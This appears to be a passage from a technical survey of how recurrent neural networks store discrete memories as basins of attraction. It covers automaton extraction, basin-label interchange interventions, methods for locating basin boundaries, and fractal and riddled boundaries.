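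Gu and colleagues replaced division with subtraction to test whether division mattered. On the delay task, the subtractive networks had much the same fixed points as the divisive ones. On the velocity task, where input keeps arriving, the subtractive networks' ring broke up into many separate basins. The two versions were about equally accurate at the trained length, so it was hard to tell from accuracy which kind of memory a network had.

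The difference appeared when Gu and colleagues extended the velocity task to 2,048 steps, eight times the trained length. The divisive networks' error kept growing, which they attribute to noise. Nothing on a flat manifold corrects a random nudge, and independent nudges of 0.01 radians per step typically add up to about 0.45 radians after 2,000 steps. A drift rule for such a network would therefore also need a random term. In the subtractive networks, the GRUs and the LSTMs, the separate basins introduced a small rounding error at the start, but they pulled the state back after each nudge, which kept the error from growing.

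## Basins of attraction as categorical variables

Separate basins keep errors from growing, but a network that relies on them can store only as many values as it has attractors. Many tasks need only a few values, and in those tasks the basin label is the natural candidate for a high-level variable.

### A label that only input can change

Under a chosen reference input, such as zero, the system has basins B₁, B₂ and so on. A state in Bᵢ has basin label i, and a state exactly on a boundary has no label. The label never changes while the reference input continues, so only a different input can cause a transition in the high-level model.

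Let V be the set of states that the network visits or that a researcher may insert. A transition rule exists if, for every basin Bᵢ and every input x, there is a single basin Bⱼ such that

F(Bᵢ ∩ V, x) ⊆ Bⱼ

The input must send all the relevant states of one basin into the same next basin, which is step consistency applied to the label. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on recurrent networks and automata, includes the same condition in its definition of a network that behaves as a finite-state machine. That definition allows any disjoint regions, not only basins, and the regions don't have to cover the whole state space.

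### Splitting a basin or keeping to its core

If half-size pulses can occur, the condition fails in the one-unit flip-flop, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t)), because a pulse of +½ makes the next state positive only when h(t) is above −0.75.

One repair is to split the negative basin at −0.75 into a deep part and a shallow part. The label then predicts the effect of a half pulse, but it no longer predicts what happens without input, when −0.5 moves to −0.76, which is deep, while −0.3 moves to −0.54, which is still shallow. Separating these cases requires another cut at −0.49, which in turn requires cuts at −0.27, −0.14 and so on without end. The single bit becomes an infinite set of labels, each corresponding to the number of steps without input the unit needs before it can withstand a half pulse.

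The other repair keeps two labels but assigns them only to a core around each attractor. The negative core contains the states at or below −0.9, the positive core contains those at or above 0.9, and at least three silent steps must follow each pulse. A pulse of +½ moves states in the negative core to between −0.46 and −0.29, and three silent steps bring them all back below −0.9. A pulse of +1 moves states in the negative core to at least 0.76, and one silent step then brings them into the positive core. If the high-level model takes one step per pulse, the rule that full pulses set the label and half pulses leave it unchanged is exact.

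This rule covers only inputs with the required spacing. Two half pulses in a row take the unit from −0.96 to −0.39 and then to 0.61, so together they switch it. The core is still usually the better repair for a trained network that spends most of its time near its attractors. It also lies away from basin boundaries, which can be highly irregular.

### Four basins as one variable or two

A two-bit flip-flop has two input channels, and a pulse on either channel sets the corresponding bit to the sign of the pulse. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, set out the 20 cases a network must get right, one for each combination of four memory states and five inputs. Their smallest network has two units:

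h₁(t+1) = tanh(3h₁(t) + 3b·h₂(t) + 6x₁(t))
h₂(t+1) = tanh(3b·h₁(t) + 3h₂(t) + 6x₂(t))

Here b is the strength of the coupling between the units. For b below about 0.47, the network has four attractors near the corners of a square.

A single four-valued label is valid if each input sends all states in a basin to the same next basin. Writing the label as two bits doesn't by itself make it two variables, since any four labels can be written that way. The split is more meaningful if each bit has its own update rule, which depends only on that bit and the input. In the flip-flop, the 20 combinations of basin and input reduce to two such rules.

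By contrast, suppose an input moves a network through four basins in a cycle. Two bits with separate rules cannot reproduce this, because if each bit always stays the same or always flips, both are back where they started after two steps, but the cycle takes four. Two bits could still describe the cycle if one bit's update depended on the other.

The inputs also determine which bits to use as variables. Four attractors can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by the first bit, by the second bit, or by whether the two bits agree. After a pulse sets the first bit, whether the bits agree depends on the second, so "agree" has no update rule of its own. If the pulses flipped bits instead of setting them, all three divisions would have their own rules, and the behaviour of the labels would give no reason to prefer one pair of variables over another.

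A network can store two separate bits without storing each in its own unit. If b is 0, the basins are the four quadrants, and each unit's sign is one bit. If b is 0.2, the state (1, −0.1) flows to the attractor near (1, 1), while (−1, −0.1) flows to the one near (−1, −1), so the second bit differs even though the second unit's activity is the same in both states. The network still performs the task without errors, so the two-bit description remains correct for the states it visits, but changing one bit alone takes more care. At b ≈ 0.47, the two attractors with unequal bits disappear, leaving only one binary variable.

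Ceni and colleagues also built a four-unit network from two independent two-unit switches. Each switch has five fixed points, so the network has 25, one for each pair. A grid of fixed points like this is a useful sign of separate variables. Three independent one-unit flip-flops would have 27 fixed points, including 12 saddles with one unstable direction. Sussillo and Barak's search of their trained three-bit network found 26 fixed points, including 16 such saddles. Their network was therefore not an exact product of three switches, even though its eight attractors stored three bits.

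### Maps of the routes between attractors

The transition rule specifies which basin comes next, but not how close the network is to making a mistake. Ceni and colleagues add this information by describing a network as an excitable network attractor, a graph whose nodes are attractors and whose arrows are possible switches. Each arrow has a threshold, the shortest distance from the first attractor to the basin of the second.

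In a coupled two-unit network, the push needed to flip one bit had a threshold of 0.49 when moving from an attractor with unequal bits to one with equal bits, and 1.39 when moving back. In the four-unit network, the threshold was about 0.83 for every one-bit switch and about 1.19 for switching both bits at once. The second value is close to √2 × 0.83, as we would expect if the two bits occupy perpendicular parts of the state space.

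Inputs cannot push a state in every direction, so the shortest route out of a basin may be irrelevant to the task. Ceni and colleagues therefore also define an input-driven threshold, which considers only where inputs can send the state. To allow for noise, they take all states within a small radius of an attractor and work out where each input could send them. If each input sends the whole neighbourhood into a single basin, the transition rule holds there. This generalises the core repair, except that the state also has to return to a core before the next pulse.

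They then trained a 500-unit network with random recurrent weights. Training changed only the output weights, but the output fed back into the network. The fixed points lay almost exactly in a plane, but the switches used a three-dimensional space around each attractor. Keeping only the directions with the most variance would therefore have preserved the stored values but removed part of the mechanism that changes them.

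In another trained network, the graph showed that small output errors came from two extra attractors created during training. At one of them, the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1), but the network still responded consistently to pulses. The best high-level variable therefore has four values rather than six, with each extra basin merged into the basin that has the same intended output. This gives the correct transitions but a slightly wrong output whenever the state is in an extra basin.

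### Extracting automata

A basin label with a valid transition rule is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and input symbol. Researchers extracted such machines from recurrent networks long before causal abstraction existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally.

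Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks with eight recurrent units to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s according to a random ten-state automaton. To extract an automaton from a trained network, they divided each unit's range into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into q⁸ cells. Starting from the initial hidden state, they fed in each symbol and added a state to the automaton whenever the network entered a new cell. A standard algorithm then merged states when the distinction between them made no difference to the output.

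For each cell, the procedure follows only the first hidden state to arrive there. It therefore assumes, without testing, that all states in a cell have the same future (step consistency). Different values of q could also give different machines from the same network, all correct on every training string.

Omlin and Giles recommend the machine with the smallest q among those that fit the training strings. After training on 1,000 strings, these machines misclassified 0.02 per cent of random strings of length 1,000, compared with 4.41 per cent for the other machines that fitted the data and 4.59 per cent for the networks themselves. With only 50 training strings, these machines had no advantage.

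An extracted machine that is more accurate than its network is a success for learning the underlying language but a problem for causal abstraction, because the two must disagree on at least 4.5 per cent of these long strings on average. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become unstable as strings get longer. The extracted machine describes behaviour that the network shows on short strings but fails to maintain on long ones.

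The grid also becomes impractical in larger networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that networks in use by then had hundreds or thousands of hidden values, and that clustering the states instead makes the result depend on the number of clusters chosen. Even so, *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) reports evidence from 500 languages that hidden states can be mapped to states of the smallest correct automaton, or to a coarser machine that merges some of that automaton's states.

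### What reliable finite-state computation requires

There is also a theoretical reason to expect attractors in such networks. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest automaton for that computation. Each automaton state q corresponds to a region containing all hidden states from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton started in q. If the network works robustly, these regions are disjoint and closed, and each has nonzero volume.

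When symbol x keeps an automaton in state q, the transition is a loop, and x must send the network's region for q into itself, as Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995) explain in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. This alone doesn't require an attractor, because each point on a line attractor also stays where it is without being an attractor itself. But Casey proves that if there is a small amount of noise at every step, such as rounding error, each loop requires an attractor in the flow for that symbol.

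In a flip-flop, zero input leaves every memory state unchanged. Each memory state therefore needs its own attractor under zero input, and the basin label identifies the memory state. This is a good reason to use basin labels in tasks with a "do nothing" input, but other tasks may have no single input that plays this role.

Tiňo and colleagues trained a two-unit network on such a case, a machine with states A, B and C. Symbol a moves B to C and leaves A and C unchanged. Symbol b swaps A and B and leaves C unchanged. Under repeated a, the network had one attracting point in the region for A and one in the region for C, so B shared a basin with C. Under repeated b, the network alternated between the regions for A and B, so A and B shared an attractor. Neither basin label alone distinguishes all three states, but the two together do, because only B shares a basin with C under a and with A under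 b.

Noise also limits what a network can store. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof*, repaired the proof of a corollary that networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, showed that arbitrarily small noise makes analog computation no more powerful than finite automata. These results suggest that reliable memory over unlimited time has to be discrete, although a line attractor can hold a continuous number for a while.

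### Kolen's objection and the replies

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extracted states may reflect how a researcher divides up the state space rather than how the network works. He starts from the usual definition in automata theory. Two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and nearby hidden states may fail this test.

Kolen's example is a three-unit network without input, whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step they all gave the same output, but after 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread across the whole attractor. However finely a researcher divides this attractor, the points within a piece eventually separate, so the extracted machine appears to behave randomly even though the network is deterministic.

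The basin label stays the same in this example because all the points stay on one attractor. But the label alone doesn't determine the output.

Kolen's second example is a point moving around a circle at a constant speed. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the point is to the left or right of a line, and records runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of almost equal length. The sequences from all possible speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, since matching the runs requires unlimited counting. Dividing the circle into three regions instead of two gives a language from a more complex class, although the motion is the same.

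Basins avoid much of this second problem because the flow determines their boundaries. The circular motion has no separate basins, so the flow gives a researcher no reason to divide it. The researcher still has to choose the reference input.

Some early replies changed the networks rather than the extraction method, so that the networks' states formed clusters by design. Kolen was unimpressed, partly because efficient algorithms for learning automata already existed. He accepted that extraction is useful to an engineer who wants the automaton and will discard the network.

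Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, give a better way to partition a network's states, because the network's output and dynamics determine the partition and the observer doesn't have to choose a grid or a number of clusters. They first divide the states into those the network accepts and those it rejects, then split any region whose states move to different regions on the same symbol. They prove that if every transition eventually becomes deterministic, the splitting stops and the resulting machine models the network exactly.

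Splitting may also continue forever, as it did for the half pulses. Blair and Pollack tested this on two-unit networks trained on seven standard sets of strings, using grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points to approximate the state space. If the finer grid gave a far larger machine, they concluded that the network probably had no exact finite description. Three of the seven networks never reached an exact finite description, even after 10,000 rounds of training. For one of them, the machine had 341 states on the coarser grid and 881 on the finer one.

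Another network classified all its training strings correctly after 371 rounds of training, but the analysis produced machines with up to 2,564 states. One more round changed the weights only slightly, yet the analysis then stopped at four states. A different network had a seven-state description even though its hidden states formed no obvious clusters. Kolen's warning therefore applies to some trained networks but not others, and neither high accuracy nor a plot of the hidden states shows whether it applies to a particular network.

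### Discrete states without separate basins

A network with only one attractor can also behave as if it had several discrete states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The networks they analysed had 150 units and received 100 random numbers as input at each step. The networks' outputs closely matched the statistics of the models.

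Without input, the networks went to a single fixed point from every random start, so the basin label under zero input has only one value, rather than one for each hidden state. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed orbit and lingered in slow regions with different output probabilities. The orbit's size grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

The slow regions don't always match the hidden states one to one either. Networks trained on longer chains of hidden states didn't add slow regions. They produced the finer gradations by changing how the output weights lined up with the orbit.

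Torre and colleagues divided the orbit by how long the network takes to change its most likely output. In the slow regions, this takes more than eight steps on average, and runs from the same state diverge if they receive different noise. The state then enters a "kick-zone", where the change takes two to eight steps and some directions are unstable. After the kick-zone, the state moves to the other slow region almost regardless of the noise.

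In the network trained on a two-state model, they traced the switches to two groups of three "kick neurons", one group for each direction of switching. The input to these neurons is strongly negative in the slow regions, close to zero in the kick-zone and positive during a switch. The neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons.

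To test this mechanism, Torre and colleagues ran the network from the same starting states with the same noise, with and without an intervention. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the noise that reached the corresponding larger population trapped the state in its current slow region. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the opposite region. Interventions on units outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact.

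Because the noise was identical across conditions, the intervention results are strong evidence that the kick neurons cause the switches. They are weaker evidence that the slow region is a high-level variable, because the interventions changed the mechanism that moves the state between regions and did not transfer a region from one run to another.

The region alone probably isn't enough to predict the next switch. In the two-state model, the chance of switching is 5 per cent at every step, however long it has been in its current state. The network should be more likely to switch soon when its state is near the kick-zone than when it has just entered the slow region. An accurate high-level model would then need a second variable for the accumulated noise. Researchers could check this by starting many runs from different places in one slow region and comparing how soon they leave.

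## Swapping a basin label between two runs

To test whether a network uses a basin label as a variable, a researcher has to replace the label in one run with the label from another. The label fixes only a region of hidden states, so the researcher must also choose a state inside that region. This choice did not arise for a position along a line attractor, because the swap formula specified exactly one new hidden state.

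### Four ways to set the label

Suppose the base run is at the state h_b in the basin of attractor a_b, and the source run is at h_s in the basin of attractor a_s. There are four natural choices for the new state:

| Swap | New state | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | h_s | Everything about the source state |
| Attractor | a_s | Only the source's label |
| Displacement | a_s + (h_b − a_b) | The base state's position relative to its attractor |
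| Smallest push | The nearest state to h_b just inside the source's basin | As much of the base state as possible |

If the attractors are loops, the attractor and displacement swaps also need a rule for choosing a point on each loop.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) defines setting a high-level variable to a value as setting the low-level variables to some state that has this value. By this definition, all four swaps are the same high-level intervention, so the high-level model predicts the same later labels and outputs for all four if the later inputs are the same.

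The one-unit flip-flop, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t)), shows how to check this. The base run is at −1.00, just after a pulse of −1 pushed it 0.04 below its attractor. The source run is at 0.61, just after two half pulses switched it to positive.

| Swap | New state | Next state, no input | Next state, pulse of −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.61 | 0.84 | −0.27 |
| Attractor | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
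| Displacement | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Smallest push | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.90 |

The four swaps all lead to the same label if no input arrives, and they also match each other after a full pulse. After a half pulse, two of the runs are positive and two are negative.

The share of tests in which the swaps disagree, d, measures how badly the abstraction fails. When the four swaps disagree, a single prediction can match at most three of them, so the interchange intervention accuracy averaged over the four cannot exceed 1 − d/4. If they disagree in 20 per cent of tests, the limit is 95 per cent. Agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because all four runs could give the same result and that result could differ from the high-level model's prediction.

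Inputs also need to arrive soon after the swap. If the network first has time to settle, all four states reach the same attractor and the differences between them disappear.

The smallest push may put the network in a state it never visits by itself, which could make the test unfair. This is a reason to report which states the abstraction covers. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to specify how they carry out each high-level intervention. In its version of the cholesterol example, treating total cholesterol as one variable causes less error if the only interventions allowed are diets that affect the two types of cholesterol similarly.

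Similarly, if the flip-flop swaps can only insert states above 0.75, a single half pulse no longer produces disagreement. A researcher can find such a limit by starting with the smallest push and moving the new state further into the basin until the later behaviour matches what follows the attractor swap.

### Why copying the whole state tests nothing

After a copy swap, the network continues from the source run's hidden state and receives the base run's later inputs. Because the hidden state is all the network keeps of the past, it then behaves exactly as it would in an ordinary run that received the source's inputs up to the swap and the base's inputs afterwards.

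The success rate of copy swaps is therefore the network's ordinary accuracy on these spliced input sequences. A network with no separate basins would pass if it performed the task correctly. Copying can reveal a bug in the experiment or a network that handles the spliced sequences badly, but it can't show how the network stores the bit.

The attractor swap has nearly the same weakness, because a run without recent input is already close to its attractor. But the swap removes any extra information in the state's displacement, such as how recently a pulse arrived. If that information affects later behaviour, the attractor and displacement swaps should give different results.

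### Changing one bit and keeping the other

In a two-bit flip-flop, a swap should be able to transfer one bit without the other. In Ceni and colleagues' two-unit network with a coupling of 0.2, for example, the base run rests at (−0.98, 0.98), where the first bit is negative and the second positive. The source run rests at (0.98, −0.98), where both bits are reversed.

Transferring the first bit should make both bits positive. Neither run is in that basin, just as neither input in the addition example had 12 as its own answer. Copying the whole source state transfers both bits, so it gives the wrong result. Using only source runs whose second bit matches the base's would avoid the error, but then the test could not show whether the bits are separate.

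The other three swaps work if a_s is replaced by the attractor for the intended combination, which is near (1, 1). The attractor swap moves the state there, and so does the displacement swap, because the base run is at rest. The smallest push is much shorter. Raising the first unit from −0.98 to −0.29 is enough, and hardly any other push is shorter. The first unit is still negative after this push, but the network then settles near (1, 1).

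The displacement swap can fail if the base run has not settled. The state (1, −0.1) belongs to the basin where both bits are positive, and its displacement from the attractor is about (0, −1.1). To make only the first bit negative, we add that displacement to (−0.98, 0.98). The result is (−0.98, −0.12), which settles near (−1, −1), so the swap also changes the second bit.

The new state never had the intended label, so this failure is not evidence against the two-bit description. Researchers should therefore start the network from each new state, run it without input and check both bits. They can then restart from the same state, send pulses on each channel and see whether each pulse changes only its channel's bit. The same check is useful for swaps learned by distributed alignment search, which don't specify in advance where in a basin the state will land.

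### A function that is zero on the boundary

The smallest push depends on where the boundary is. We can find one boundary point on a line between two attractors by running the network from the midpoint, keeping the half of the line whose ends lead to different attractors, and repeating. But in a network with many units, a few such points reveal little about the whole boundary.

Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, instead train a neural network to approximate a function ψ of the hidden state. As the state moves without input, ψ should satisfy

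dψ/dt = λψ

for some positive number λ. Its value along any path is then ψ(h(0))exp(λt). Positive values grow, negative values become more negative, and zero stays zero.

A state exactly on the boundary never reaches either attractor. In the simplest case it approaches a saddle, where a smooth ψ has a finite value. A nonzero ψ would grow exponentially along the way and contradict this, so ψ must be zero everywhere on the boundary. As a state approaches an attractor, ψ goes to infinity. Mathematicians call a function with this growth rule a Koopman eigenfunction.

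For the one-dimensional system dx/dt = x − x³, the attractors are at 1 and −1 and the boundary is at 0. With λ = 1, the solution between the attractors is

ψ(x) = x / √(1 − x²)

A state at x = 0.1 has ψ of about 0.10. After three time units, ψ has grown by a factor of 20 to about 2.02, which corresponds to x = 0.90.

Larger systems have no such formula, but the chain rule turns the growth condition into an equation that can be checked at a single state:

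∇ψ(h)·f(h) = λψ(h)

Here f(h) is the velocity of the hidden state and ∇ψ is the direction in which ψ rises fastest. Training draws many states and reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, without running the network forward from each state.

Close to a saddle h*, the equation has the solution ψ(h) = ℓ·(h − h*), where ℓ is the left eigenvector for the direction in which states move away from the saddle. Like the selection vector of a line attractor, ℓ determines the effect of a perturbation. After the perturbation, ψ grows, whereas the value stored on a line attractor stays constant.

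### How the learned function can go wrong

The equation also has useless solutions, the simplest being ψ = 0 everywhere. To rule this out, Dabholkar and Barak divide the error by its value when the right-hand sides are shuffled among the sampled states. Setting ψ to zero everywhere does not make this ratio small.

A function can also be correct in one basin and zero throughout the other, which hides the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak therefore add a penalty when the average of ψ is far from zero compared with its spread. The penalty encourages ψ to be positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

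When a system has several boundaries, ψ may detect only some of them. For example, if a system consists of two independent switches, and A(x) and B(y) each satisfy the equation for one switch, then A(x)^μ B(y)^(1−μ) satisfies the equation for the whole system for any number μ. When μ = 1, this product does not depend on the second switch. Dabholkar and Barak train several functions on samples around different boundary points, then combine them with a geometric mean, which is zero wherever any of the functions is zero.

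For a one-bit swap, it would be better to keep the functions separate, because the combined function shows that the state has reached a boundary but not which bit will change there. If ψ₁ is zero only where the first bit changes and ψ₂ only where the second changes, their signs give the two bits. Swapping only the first bit then takes the smallest push that changes the sign of ψ₁ and preserves the sign of ψ₂.

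The choice of λ makes training easier or harder but doesn't move the boundary. A small error in the equation may still produce a large error in the boundary, so the result needs checking by simulation.

### Aiming across the boundary

The shortest path into another basin does not always point towards that basin's attractor. Suppose the attractors are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the boundary between their basins is the line 3x + 4y = 0. From the left attractor, the boundary is 2 units away in the direction of the right attractor, but only 1.2 units away along the perpendicular. A push of 1.5 units towards the right attractor therefore ends at (−0.5, 0) and the state returns, while a push of 1.5 units perpendicular to the boundary ends at (−1.1, 1.2) and the state switches basins.

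Dabholkar and Barak studied a three-unit GRU with four attractors, trained as a two-bit flip-flop. Two learned functions each captured the boundary for one direction. Dabholkar and Barak applied two pushes of equal size from the same starting state. The push aimed at the desired attractor did not move the state into that attractor's basin, but the push aimed across the boundary did.

They then trained a 64-unit network as a one-bit flip-flop. A boundary in 64 dimensions can't be plotted, so they drew random curves from one attractor to the other, knowing each curve had to cross the boundary. They ran the network from 100 points along each curve to find the true crossing, which closely matched the point where ψ was zero.

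To find a small push, they searched for a state near the starting state with ψ close to zero. The resulting push was shorter than both the straight route towards the other attractor and the pushes to the crossings on the random curves. This supports the method, though the search can miss a still shorter push. The search targets the boundary, so a swap has to go slightly further, and delays and noise can affect a state that has only just crossed.

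The method can find boundaries that contain no fixed points. In one test system, the state circled at a constant rate and settled at a radius of 1 or 3. The boundary was an unstable loop at radius 2, which ψ recovered but a search for fixed points would miss. The method also found the boundary between healthy and diseased states in an 11-dimensional model of mouse gut bacteria, at least in the two-dimensional slice tested.

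ψ is still hard for a neural network to approximate because it becomes infinite at the attractors. *Separatrix Locator*, a UniReps follow-up on the same method, replaces ψ with ψ/√(1 + ψ²), which has the same zeros but stays between −1 and 1. This new function follows the same rule as x in the one-dimensional example, apart from the speed. Without input, its next value depends only on its present value, so it is a step-consistent summary whose sign is the basin label.

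A different approach is to train a classifier to predict which basin a state belongs to. *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (2026) combines this with a model that generates new states where the classifier is uncertain, since these should lie near a boundary. But a finite classifier smooths out fine detail in the boundary, and training on more examples from one basin than another biases where it places the boundary. In a swap, either error could make the estimated smallest push stop short of the intended basin or go further than necessary.

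### Switching decisions in mouse cortex

The UniReps follow-up also tested the method on a 668-unit network that reproduces recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, an area involved in planning movements. The predicted boundary again closely matched the simulated one, and the smallest push was shorter than one aimed at the other attractor. Dabholkar and Barak also describe restricting the push to a brief pulse on neurons the experimenter chooses, which makes the result more useful for experiments because stimulating neurons with light can't move a living brain's activity in every direction.

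In *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex*, Inagaki and colleagues (2019) had already recorded neurons in this area and briefly disturbed their activity with light. Their mice had to remember during a delay which movement to make. The researchers compared the results with network models.

During the delay, activity moved towards separate end points that corresponded to different movement directions. After a disturbance, it usually returned to the end point it had been approaching. Occasionally it moved to the other end point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement.

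We would expect this from two basins. On a line attractor, a shift along the line would have persisted, as it did in the hypothalamus of mice that watched fights. The wrong movements also link the end points to behaviour, which the hypothalamus experiment did not do for positions on its line.

But the disturbances were not swaps, because the researchers did not transfer a state from another trial or choose in advance which trials would switch. The light may also have affected other brain areas that influenced both the end point and the movement. A closer test would push activity just across the predicted boundary on some trials and close to the other end point on others. If the label determines the movement, the mice should make the same wrong movement in both cases.

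## Boundaries where the basin label is unreliable

An intervention that barely moves the hidden state across a basin boundary changes its basin label, but the network's behavior may take a long time to reflect the change. Noise or a rounding error can also push the state back across the boundary before the network settles. The severity of these problems depends on the boundary's shape and on how often swapped-in states land near it.

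### Delay

In the earlier system dx/dt = x − x³, with attractors at 1 and −1 and the boundary at 0, ψ(x) = x/√(1 − x²) grows by a factor of e in each time unit. It equals 2.06 at x = 0.9, so a state that starts at a small positive x₀ reaches 0.9 after a time of about

t = ln(2.06/x₀)

Getting within 0.1 of an attractor takes 5.3 time units from x₀ = 0.01 and 9.9 from x₀ = 0.0001. Starting a hundred times closer to the boundary therefore adds only 4.6 time units, although the delay grows without limit as x₀ approaches zero. Long delays are rare if starting states are spread evenly between −1 and 1. About 1.4 per cent of states need more than 5 time units, and about 0.01 per cent need more than 10.

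In this system, x has the right sign from the start, but in a network with several units, an early readout can have the wrong sign. In Ceni and colleagues' two-unit network with a coupling of 0.2, for example, the state (1, −0.29) belongs to the basin where both bits are positive, but the second unit's activity goes from −0.29 to −0.26, −0.19 and 0.02 before it climbs towards 1. A test that reads the second bit one or two steps after a swap would count this as a failure, even though the swap set the label correctly.

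Waiting longer corrects the readout, but an input can still change the label during the wait. At x = 0.01, an input that moves the state by −0.02 reverses the label, while the same input has no lasting effect at x = 1. The delay also means that studying boundaries takes more computation. Dabholkar and Barak point out that simulations slow down near a boundary, where researchers most need them.

### Noise

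When the updates are noisy, a probability has to replace the basin label. The committor q(h) is the probability that a run starting at h reaches attractor A before attractor B. It is 1 at A and 0 at B, and everywhere else q(h) equals the average of q over the possible next states.

Suppose the system above also receives a random push in each short time step dt, with a standard deviation of 0.1√dt. The probability of reaching 1 before −1 is then

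| Starting state | Committor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.997 |

Noise therefore widens the boundary from a point into a band. The committor is between 0.01 and 0.99 within about 0.16 of zero, and outside that band the ordinary label is almost always right. Doubling the noise roughly doubles the band's width.

### Irregular boundaries

Even without noise, researchers know or control a hidden state only to within some error ε. The label is uncertain if a change of that size could move the state into another basin. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) measured how the fraction f of uncertain states depends on the error:

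f(ε) ∝ ε^α

The number α is the uncertainty exponent. A smooth boundary has α = 1, so a thousandfold gain in precision makes uncertain states a thousand times rarer. If α = 0.2, the same gain makes them only about four times rarer, since 1,000^0.2 ≈ 4. Making them ten times rarer would take a 100,000-fold gain in precision.

To estimate α, a researcher picks many states at random and runs the system from each one and from the points a distance ε to either side. A state counts as uncertain if the three runs don't all reach the same attractor. The researcher repeats this for many values of ε and plots the fraction f of uncertain states against ε on logarithmic axes, which gives a line with slope α. The boundary then has dimension N − α in an N-dimensional state space (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009, *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*). An ordinary surface has dimension N − 1, while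 a boundary with α near zero almost fills the space.

Stretching and folding can produce such a boundary. In an example that Aguirre and colleagues describe, one step of the system stretches a rectangle of states into an S shape that crosses the original rectangle three times. This divides the rectangle into seven vertical stripes. Two leave to the left and reach one attractor, two leave to the right and reach the other, and the three in between stay inside. The next step divides each of those three into seven thinner stripes, and so on.

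If the stripes are equally wide, 3/7 of the undecided states remain undecided after each step. After five steps, the undecided states occupy only 1.4 per cent of the rectangle, but they are spread over 243 stripes, each 1/16,807 of the rectangle's width. The exponent is about 0.44, so a thousandfold gain in precision makes uncertain states about 20 times rarer.

Model neurons can have much lower exponents. In *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), cutting uncertainty about the final state tenfold requires knowing the initial state about 400,000 (10^5.6) times more precisely. That system is a set of equations for coupled neurons, not a trained network.

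A system with three or more attractors can also have Wada basins, in which every boundary point of one basin is also a boundary point of at least two others. Even a very small error could then make a swap meant to change label 1 to label 2 land in basin 3.

*Basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues, 2016) provides a quick test for fractal boundaries. The test divides the state space into boxes and measures how mixed the labels in each box are by computing their entropy. If the average entropy of the boxes on the boundary exceeds log 2, the boundary is fractal. A one-bit memory has only two labels, so the entropy of a box can't exceed log 2 and the test can't detect a fractal boundary.

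### Riddled basins

A fractal boundary leaves open regions where the label is reliable. A riddled basin has no such regions, because every state in it has states from another basin arbitrarily close by. Aguirre and colleagues note that the whole basin is then a boundary. Basins that are each riddled with the others are called intermingled.

Strict riddling needs a weaker definition of an attractor than the one used so far, which required all states within some distance of the attractor to flow to it. Under the earlier definition, a basin can't be riddled if the network's update is continuous. Any state h in the basin comes within that distance of the attractor after some number of steps, and by continuity so do all states close enough to h. Every state in the basin therefore has a neighbourhood that also lies in the basin, but this neighbourhood may be smaller than the computer's rounding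 error.

In *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing*, Kong and Lai (2026) found something close to this in trained networks. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed random connections, and training changes only its output weights. Their network stored six or ten repeating patterns as attractors and could continue each pattern by itself when they fed its output back as input.

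When the network was run from each point on two-dimensional slices through its state space, every basin had a solid "head" around its attractor and thin "tentacles" that wound between those of the other basins. The uncertainty exponent was 0.086 with six memories and 0.018 with ten. With ten memories, specifying the states 100,000 times more precisely removed less than a fifth of the uncertainty about which basin they belonged to. Large basins don't guarantee reliable labels, since all 1,200 random starting states in the six-memory network reached a stored pattern and each pattern attracted a substantial share of them.

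Kong and Lai call these regions "riddled-like" and don't claim strict riddling. They also found similar regions in one recurrent network trained by backpropagation, but a single example doesn't show how common they are. Dabholkar and Barak found no sign of them at the boundaries they checked in their 64-unit flip-flop, though they looked for one crossing on each curve between the attractors and did not measure an exponent.

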